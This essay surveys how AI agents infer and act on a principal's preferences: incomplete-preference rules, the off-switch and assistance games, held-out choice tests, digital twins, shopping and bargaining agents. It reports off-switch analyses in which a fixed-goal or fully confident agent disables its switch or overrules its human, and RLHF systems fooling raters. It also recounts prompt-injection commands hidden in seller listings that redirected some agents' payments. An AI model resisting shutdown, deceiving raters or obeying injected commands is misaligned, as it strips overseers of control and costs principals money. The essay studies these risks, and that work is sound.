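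Elicitation is harder because the agent has to find two outcomes that the principal would rank the same way whatever her tastes turn out to be, and then relate her other answers to those outcomes, usually with gambles. If she says only that she prefers Y to X, the agent learns the order but not how much she prefers Y.

The condition also assumes that the step from the worst ticket to the best is equally important under every candidate, which gambles can't test. Perhaps a principal who cares most about refunds is short of money, so a bad ticket would hurt her more. Her choices among gambles would look the same either way, much as the freelancer's purchases looked like those of a woman with different beliefs. The assumption is still the builder's, though it seems tolerable for one person buying one ticket.

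### Acting only when the candidates agree

The agent can avoid the problem of scale by ranking one act above another only when every candidate does:

$$a \succsim b \quad\text{exactly when}\quad EU_i(a) \ge EU_i(b) \text{ for every } i.$$

The rule compares options under one candidate utility function at a time, so multiplying a candidate by 4 has no effect. The agent also doesn't need to know how likely each candidate is. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved, roughly, that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except completeness, some set of utility functions represents those preferences under this rule.

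The customer in the previous section had one of two possible utilities, either minus the cost or that of a risk-averse person. At a 10% chance of travel, ticket A is the worst option under both, so the agent can discard it. But waiting is better than ticket B under the first utility and worse under the second, so the rule doesn't rank those two options.

The agent's next step depends on why there is a gap. If the customer knows which option she prefers, the agent can settle the matter with one question. But she may not know. Blume and colleagues suggest that a set of utility functions can represent a person's lack of confidence in her own tastes, perhaps because she hasn't had time to think them through. She may also be unable to compare the goods however long she thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such incommensurable goods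 among four main challenges to expected utility. In either case, further questions may only push her into inventing an answer, so the agent would do better to show her both options and let her pick.

If the agent can't reach its principal, it still has to choose from the acts that no other act beats under every candidate utility function. For problems with several linked decisions, *An Axiomatic Framework for Influence Diagram Computation with Partially Ordered Preferences* (Wilson and Marinescu, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds the best attainable expected utilities when some can't be ranked against each other. From the remaining acts, the agent could take the one that is easiest to undo, average the candidates' utilities on an anchored scale, or minimise its maximum regret, as it did when selecting questions. Like averaging, minimising regret needs a common scale, because it compares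 the sizes of losses under different candidates.

An agent that picks freely among unranked acts can still leave the customer worse off after several steps. Suppose it plans to wait, changes to B, then changes back for a fee of 1 euro. Neither change breaks the rule, because B is unranked against waiting with or without the fee. But the customer ends up waiting and paying 1 euro, which is worse under both candidates than waiting without the fee. To prevent this, the agent has to remember the options it has given up and refuse any option that is worse than one of them under every candidate.

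The rule's usefulness also depends on which candidate utility functions the builder includes. If the builder leaves in one odd function under which she enjoys paying more, the agent can't rank a ticket at 100 euros above the same ticket at 240.

### What asking is worth

The agent can also let the principal decide, instead of taking its uncertainty as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the value of doing this by studying when a machine would let a person switch it off. As Stuart Russell has pointed out, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

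"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot whose goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A ticket agent faces the same choice when it could exchange its principal's seat for a cheaper one on an earlier train. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she doesn't mind the earlier start, in which case the exchange is worth 10 euros to her. If she does mind, the exchange leaves her worse off by the equivalent of 20 euros.

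| | She doesn't mind (60%) | She minds (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange without asking | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Drop the idea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, and she always decides correctly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Ask, and she errs one time in five | 8 | −4 | 3.2 |

If she always decides correctly, she accepts the exchange in the 60% of cases where it helps her and refuses it otherwise, which gives an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in five, she accepts a good exchange 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The expected value falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still better than not asking.

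Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

Asking has value only because her answer depends on what she wants. If she answered by tossing a coin, the agent would get the average of −2 and 0, which is worse than dropping the idea. A robot that treats being switched off as a random event therefore has no reason to leave its off switch working.

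### A principal who makes mistakes

In the example, asking stops being worthwhile only if the principal errs more than about 43% of the time. The threshold is much lower for a more confident agent. If the agent is 90% sure that she doesn't mind, exchanging without asking is worth 7 euros. Asking is worth 9 euros if she never errs, but only 6.8 euros if she errs one time in five, so in that case the agent exchanges without asking.

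It is sometimes sensible for an agent not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car has accurate information about what it should do and he can't judge its driving.

People also err less when more is at stake. The paper models this with the softmax formula $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, which gives the probability that the human lets an act of utility $U$ go ahead. Here a larger $\beta$ means more errors. With $\beta = 10$, the principal wrongly refuses a good exchange 27% of the time and wrongly accepts a bad one 12% of the time. At the original 60% odds, asking is then worth about 3.4 euros.

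If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the act improves, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good acts from bad. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

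*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises these assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an *assistance game*, in which a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Alan Fern and colleagues studied such problems in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed them in 2016 under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*.

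The ticket agent can't directly observe the principal's utility function, but it is scored on how good the result is for her. The agent can ask, wait or buy. The principal can answer questions, reject proposals or buy something herself.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a system for replies that people rate highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that such a system can gain by fooling its raters. It also has little reason to ask a clarifying question if raters judge one reply at a time. An assistance game instead scores the system by how well off the principal is, so deceiving her gains nothing unless it makes her better off, and a question is worth asking if it leads to a better purchase.

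The principal can also help by choosing actions that reveal her tastes. She might reject a tolerable 6 a.m. train so that the agent learns sooner that she hates such trains, but she then loses that ticket. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) treats this conflict between informing the agent and getting a good result now as the core of the problem.

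### Objections and replies

An agent that starts with the wrong probabilities may not ask when it should. Suppose it considers it 99% likely that the principal doesn't mind the earlier train. It then values asking at 9.9 euros, even assuming she always answers correctly, and exchanging the ticket without asking at 9.7 euros, so it won't ask if interrupting her costs more than 0.2 euros. If she does mind, she loses 20 euros. And if the agent assigns zero probability to her true utility function, no answer she gives can raise that probability.

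The builder can make the agent less certain of the principal's utilities, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot does best for its users, on average, when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Adding more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it provides, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. An underconfident ticket agent, for example, would ask about every fare and might still propose the wrong one.

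A second objection applies even if the agent starts with good probabilities. As the agent learns, it becomes more certain, and the value of asking the principal shrinks towards zero. If she sometimes errs, the value eventually becomes negative, and the agent estimates that it would do better to overrule her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites an Arbital article that calls this the "problem of fully updated deference". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also finds that an uncertain agent does best to defer to a rational human. An agent that is already certain gains nothing by deferring to her.

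Defenders can reply that tastes vary from trip to trip, so the agent may never be able to stop asking. This is a better reply than saying that an agent that knows what she wants helps her by preventing her mistakes, since an agent that is certain and wrong would act the same way. The builder can also give her a right to cancel that doesn't depend on the agent's calculations. In the 90% example, always asking costs 0.2 euros by the agent's own estimate, which is cheap protection against that estimate being wrong. But the rule then comes from the builder, and the off-switch argument was attractive because it relied on the agent's uncertainty instead.

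Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that the human's decision is the only source of information in their game about what she wants. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. Similarly, a ticket agent could search the user's email instead of asking her, which she may like even less than being asked.

Finally, the agent should weigh the value of a question against the bother of being interrupted. If a question about the exchange bothers the principal as much as losing 4 euros would, and she answers wrongly one time in five, the agent should drop the idea. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that an agent can safely ignore information about utilities when getting it is more trouble than it is worth. But an agent that values its questions one at a time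 may ask too few. Suppose the exchange is worth 10 euros if she minds neither the earlier start nor standing, each with a 60% chance independently, and −20 otherwise. After one favourable answer, the exchange is still worth −2, so a single question has no value. Asking both is worth 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 euros. If each question bothers her as much as losing 1 euro would, and the agent asks the second only after a favourable answer to the first, the expected bother is equivalent to 1.6 euros, which leaves an expected net gain of 2 euros.

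### Solving larger games

The examples above have two or three possible utility functions. Earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about both the goal and the person's behaviour quickly becomes too hard to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In it, an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

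The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their program, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the builder will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through plans. With one simulated builder, AssistanceZero completed about 27% of the house itself, compared with 7% for the best PPO version, and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

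The assistant's success depends on how well the simulated builder resembles a real one. Simulated builders that only maximised their score worked much faster than people and predicted people's actions poorly. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by combining planning with imitation of recorded players, although the recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people.

They then tested the assistant with real players. After a practice round, each player built the same house alone and with three different assistants.

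| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Program trained to imitate a human assistant | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones. The study didn't include an assistant trained with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Laidlaw and colleagues thought hard to apply to this game.

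The experiment is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while unsure which of a vast number of goals a person has. It is less informative about the objections above. The new houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting assumptions were roughly right, and the players had a fixed plan to copy. But a traveller may want something no earlier customer wanted, or may not know what she wants. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way, with one model playing a user with a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it, but they leave this to future work.

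Ananthakrishnan and colleagues model a person and an assistant who meet over many rounds, where the person's preferences may differ in each. Even a small game, with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, has about 30 billion joint strategies. They give the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee. With these methods, the pair's total reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

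Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from that 63% grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the assistant agree at the start on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to strategies for the assistant, halving the average shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

The guarantee places heavy demands on a ticket agent's principal. She has to follow a learning algorithm too, and she would need to report how good every purchase was, because the assistant has to observe the reward after each round. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. An agent whose warnings made her afraid of cancellations would violate this last condition. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without it, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn.

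## Testing whether the agent chooses as its principal would

Before a traveller relies on an agent to buy her tickets, its developer can test it on choices that she has made and the agent hasn't seen. This test is useful because the agent buys tickets while she is at work, so she sees only the ticket it bought, whereas the players who built houses with AssistanceZero could see whether it was helping.

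Suppose the principal picks one of two tickets from each of 300 menus. The builder gives the agent 200 of her answers, holds back the other 100, and has the agent choose for her from those 100 menus. Two weeks later, she chooses from the same 100 menus again. This second round measures her consistency, because it would be unfair to expect the agent to match answers she doesn't repeat. If the agent matches her first answers on 68 menus and she matches them on 85, the agent's score is 68/85 = 0.80.

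### What the ratio hides

If the principal chose the refundable ticket on 65 of the 100 menus, an agent that always chose that ticket would score 0.65. A score of 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the agent has learned four fifths of what there is to know about her.

| Agent | Agreement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.59 |
| Always picks the refundable ticket | 65% | 0.76 |
| The agent being tested | 68% | 0.80 |
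| Knows her tastes exactly | about 92% | 1.08 |

The agent is barely better than a rule that always picks her most common choice. The last row shows that scores above 1 are possible. If she picks the ticket she prefers with probability $p$ each time, and her slips are independent, she repeats an answer when she picks the preferred ticket twice or slips twice. Then $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.85$, so $p$ is about 0.92. An agent that never slipped would agree with her about 92% of the time, while she agrees with herself 85% of the time.

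With only 100 menus, chance alone could also move the agent's 68% by about nine points either way, so the ratio could be between 0.69 and 0.91.

The ratio also counts every disagreement equally. Two agents that each disagree with her on 32 menus both score 0.80, even if their mistakes cost her very different amounts. Suppose the first always picks a ticket that is worse for her by the equivalent of 2 euros, which costs her 64 euros in total. The second does the same on 31 menus but buys a useless ticket on the remaining menu and loses her 240 euros, for a total of 302. The test also has a 61% chance of missing a mistake that the agent makes once in 200 purchases.

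The builder should therefore report the average loss and the worst loss next to the ratio, and add menus that test for serious mistakes, with options such as a cheap student fare or a train at 4 a.m. Some of the held-back menus should also differ in kind from the ones the agent learned from. For instance, the three explanations of why a principal kept buying ticket A gave the same predictions on every menu until ticket D appeared.

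When the agent and the principal choose different tickets, the principal may have made the mistake, perhaps because she overlooked a refund. The builder can show her both tickets, without saying who picked which, and ask which she would keep.

### A thousand interviewed people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used this comparison on a large scale. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. The people and their simulations both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used US survey of backgrounds and attitudes, and the people answered again two weeks later.

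The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers, and people matched 81.25% of their own when asked again, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71. Those four facts therefore accounted for most of the score, and the interview added 0.14. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of the interview, the ratio was still 0.79.

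The simulations did worse when money was at stake. In five economic games, including one where a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger, simulations based on interviews were no more accurate than those based on demographic facts.

A larger test soon gave less encouraging results. It used *digital twins*, which are language models given detailed data about one person. The data came from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. In that dataset's own first test, the twins matched people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own when asked again. The larger test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), compared 1,784 of the same people with their twins on 164 outcomes, in 19 new studies on subjects from luxury goods to hiring algorithms.

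| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, where the gap is measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Random answers score 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. Adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely improved accuracy. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own.

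Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question, so it shows how well the twins could tell people apart, for example by predicting who would be keener than others to share an article. Park and colleagues calculated theirs across questions for each person and got much higher figures. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two measures separately. An agent can do well when the correlation is calculated across questions, even without any information about its principal. Almost everyone would rather pay 20 euros than 240, so an agent that treats her as typical will get most of her pattern of answers right.

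Park and colleagues have since revised their paper, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adding survey answers to the interviews. They confirmed that a simulation based on demographic facts agrees more with a generic simulation (75% of answers) than with the person (61%). A simulation based on both interview and survey data agreed with the person on 73% of answers and with the generic simulation on 64%. People agreed with themselves 80% of the time.

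Some of the gap between the two studies probably comes from differences in the questions. Peng and colleagues tested twins on new subjects, while the revised paper suggests that surveys predict attitudes well partly because the test is another survey. This is encouraging for a ticket agent, which can learn from past tickets. But knowing more about a person's opinions did not help the model predict what she would do with money in the games. None of the revised study's simulations that worked from a description of the person predicted these choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. Their average errors, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.28 for that guess and 0.21 for people repeating their own choices.

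### Agents that shop

Other researchers have studied what agents buy when they have no individual principal. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They told language models to buy something suitable for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. They also ran simpler tests in which one product was clearly the right choice.

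The three newest models tested almost always followed instructions about budget, brand or colour. They also favoured lower prices, higher ratings and more reviews, as most customers would. But they sometimes missed small advantages, and they responded strongly to things that shouldn't matter.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a product that was 1% cheaper and otherwise identical | 0.5% | 9.3% | 1.0% |
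| Missed a product rated 0.1 higher and otherwise identical | 28.7% | 15.1% | 0% |
| Price increase offset by moving from the bottom row to the top | about 100% | about 100% | 17% |
| Chance of buying a product, normally 10%, if it has an "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| The same, if it has a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The third row is the most worrying for a principal. Picking the top product does no harm when all eight are equally good, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about as likely to buy a product in the top row as the same product at half the price in the bottom row. The models also preferred different columns, so a shop can't correct for this with one layout.

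Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges, but some of the position effect remained. The effect also remained when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data, so it doesn't come from how the models read images.

The models' response to badges is harder to judge. An "Overall Pick" badge on a real site may reflect something useful, and people respond to badges too. In the experiment, though, the badges were assigned at random, so the models gave weight to something that carried no information. A site could exploit this tendency by assigning badges to increase its own profits.

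Sellers can also exploit the models' preferences. Allouah and colleagues had another language model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The new description made no significant difference in three quarters of the trials, but in one trial it raised the product's market share by 23.6 percentage points.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, gave the sellers agents too. In its simulated market, agents for 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a contractor among 300 businesses, asked the businesses' agents about prices and services, and paid for an offer. Each customer had a fixed list of requirements. Her utility was the value of having them all met minus the price, and an order that missed any was worth nothing to her.

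When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total utility. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the customers' total utility by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found.

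The agents also tended to take the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They almost never chose the third. This tendency hurts the customer only when a better offer would have come later, but it gives businesses more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices. Bansal and colleagues suspect it is one reason why longer lists hurt, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

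By contrast, position in the search results hardly affected the strongest models. GPT-4.1 showed almost no position preference there, although it strongly favoured the first column in the mock shop. So a builder can't assume an agent that passes a test on one site will behave the same way on another.

Stronger models also resisted dishonest sellers better. The researchers had some businesses claim false awards, invent reviews or hide commands to the customer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business.

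All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. In the mock shop, newer versions were usually better at spotting the cheapest product. But an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the builder needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Agents that bargain

A bargaining agent has to know what its principal values and use that knowledge against someone who wants something else. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate deals with several attributes. Models that received information about the other side's preferences understood it early and accurately, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often conceded what they thought the other side wanted without asking for something valuable in return. The final agreements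 depended heavily on the opening offers and much less on how much each side valued each attribute.

An agent like this might get the seat but give up the earlier arrival because of the seller's opening offer, even though the principal valued the seat at 40 euros and the earlier arrival at 60. It could state her preferences correctly and still make the wrong deal, so testing only whether it can predict her choices would miss the problem.

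The choice of model also affects the outcome. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models favoured the buyer and others the seller, whatever the scenario, and some claimed to have alternative offers that didn't exist. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that left their side worse off than no deal. Two principals with the same tastes could therefore get different results because one has a better model.

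An agent can achieve a good total and still have a weakness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs built for the game. The specialised programs gained the most. Agents based on GPT-4o did as well as people, but by making generous proposals that the other side was likely to accept, while people tended to insist on fairness. A seller who noticed this could take advantage of the agents.

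### The model's own preferences

Besides crude preferences such as favouring the top row, a language model may also have preferences about matters of substance, which could influence what it does for a principal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for these by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders, requiring an answer of "A" or "B". They then combined the answers and fitted a utility function to them, using the same bell-curve formula that Siththaranjan and colleagues used for replies.

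The larger models' choices showed several signs of coherence. Their preferences seldom formed cycles. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

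Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny such a preference if asked directly. They got this figure by fitting a curve to many choices about different numbers of lives, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve.

The main objection to this method is that a model's answers can change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. *Style over Story* (2025) reviews several studies that found such effects. In *LLM-Based Community Surveys for Operational Decision Making in Interconnected Utility Infrastructures* (2025), a model ranked nine repairs to local services. When the researchers reworded the question, the model reversed the order of 10 of the 36 pairs of repairs (a Kendall's tau of 0.44 between the two rankings), but the same three repairs stayed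 at the top.

Asking each question in both orders partly corrects for order effects. If a model always picks the outcome listed first, its answers cancel out and the method treats it as indifferent. That is a reasonable way to measure the model's underlying preferences, but an agent buying tickets sees each menu once, in one order. An agent that seems indifferent on average could still buy whatever the seller lists first.

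Later work has confirmed the coherence in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. It is less clear whether models act on these preferences. The same paper describes "A Utility-Behavior Gap" in its subtitle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions instead of offering two options, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60% of the time.

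*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates the gap more carefully. It estimates a model's preferences together with its rate of random errors, and compares the preferences the model shows in 15 sets of simple choices with those it shows in strategic games.

### Coherent but unfaithful

A model with perfectly coherent preferences could still be a bad agent, because those preferences might not be the principal's. The agent that scored tickets on price alone would book the 4 a.m. train, even though it would pass every test for cycles and fit a utility function exactly.

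A faithful agent might even look incoherent. If the principal makes Allais's choices and stands by them, an agent that chooses as she would must break the independence axiom too. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were often more rational than the people they represented, which made them worse at predicting those people. A principal may well not want an agent to copy her inconsistencies, but the builder can't find out whether she does by checking the agent for coherence.

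An agent's estimates of its principal's utilities can also be less consistent than the model's own preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that the numbers a model produces from a description of someone's tastes do not fit any single stable utility function in dollars.

To check whether the model's preferences are replacing the principal's, the builder can give the agent the same menus three times: with her profile, with the profile of someone who has opposite tastes, and with no profile. If she hates early starts and the other traveller loves them, the agent should buy them different trains. If it buys the same train all three times, it isn't using her profile, even if she happens to like that train.
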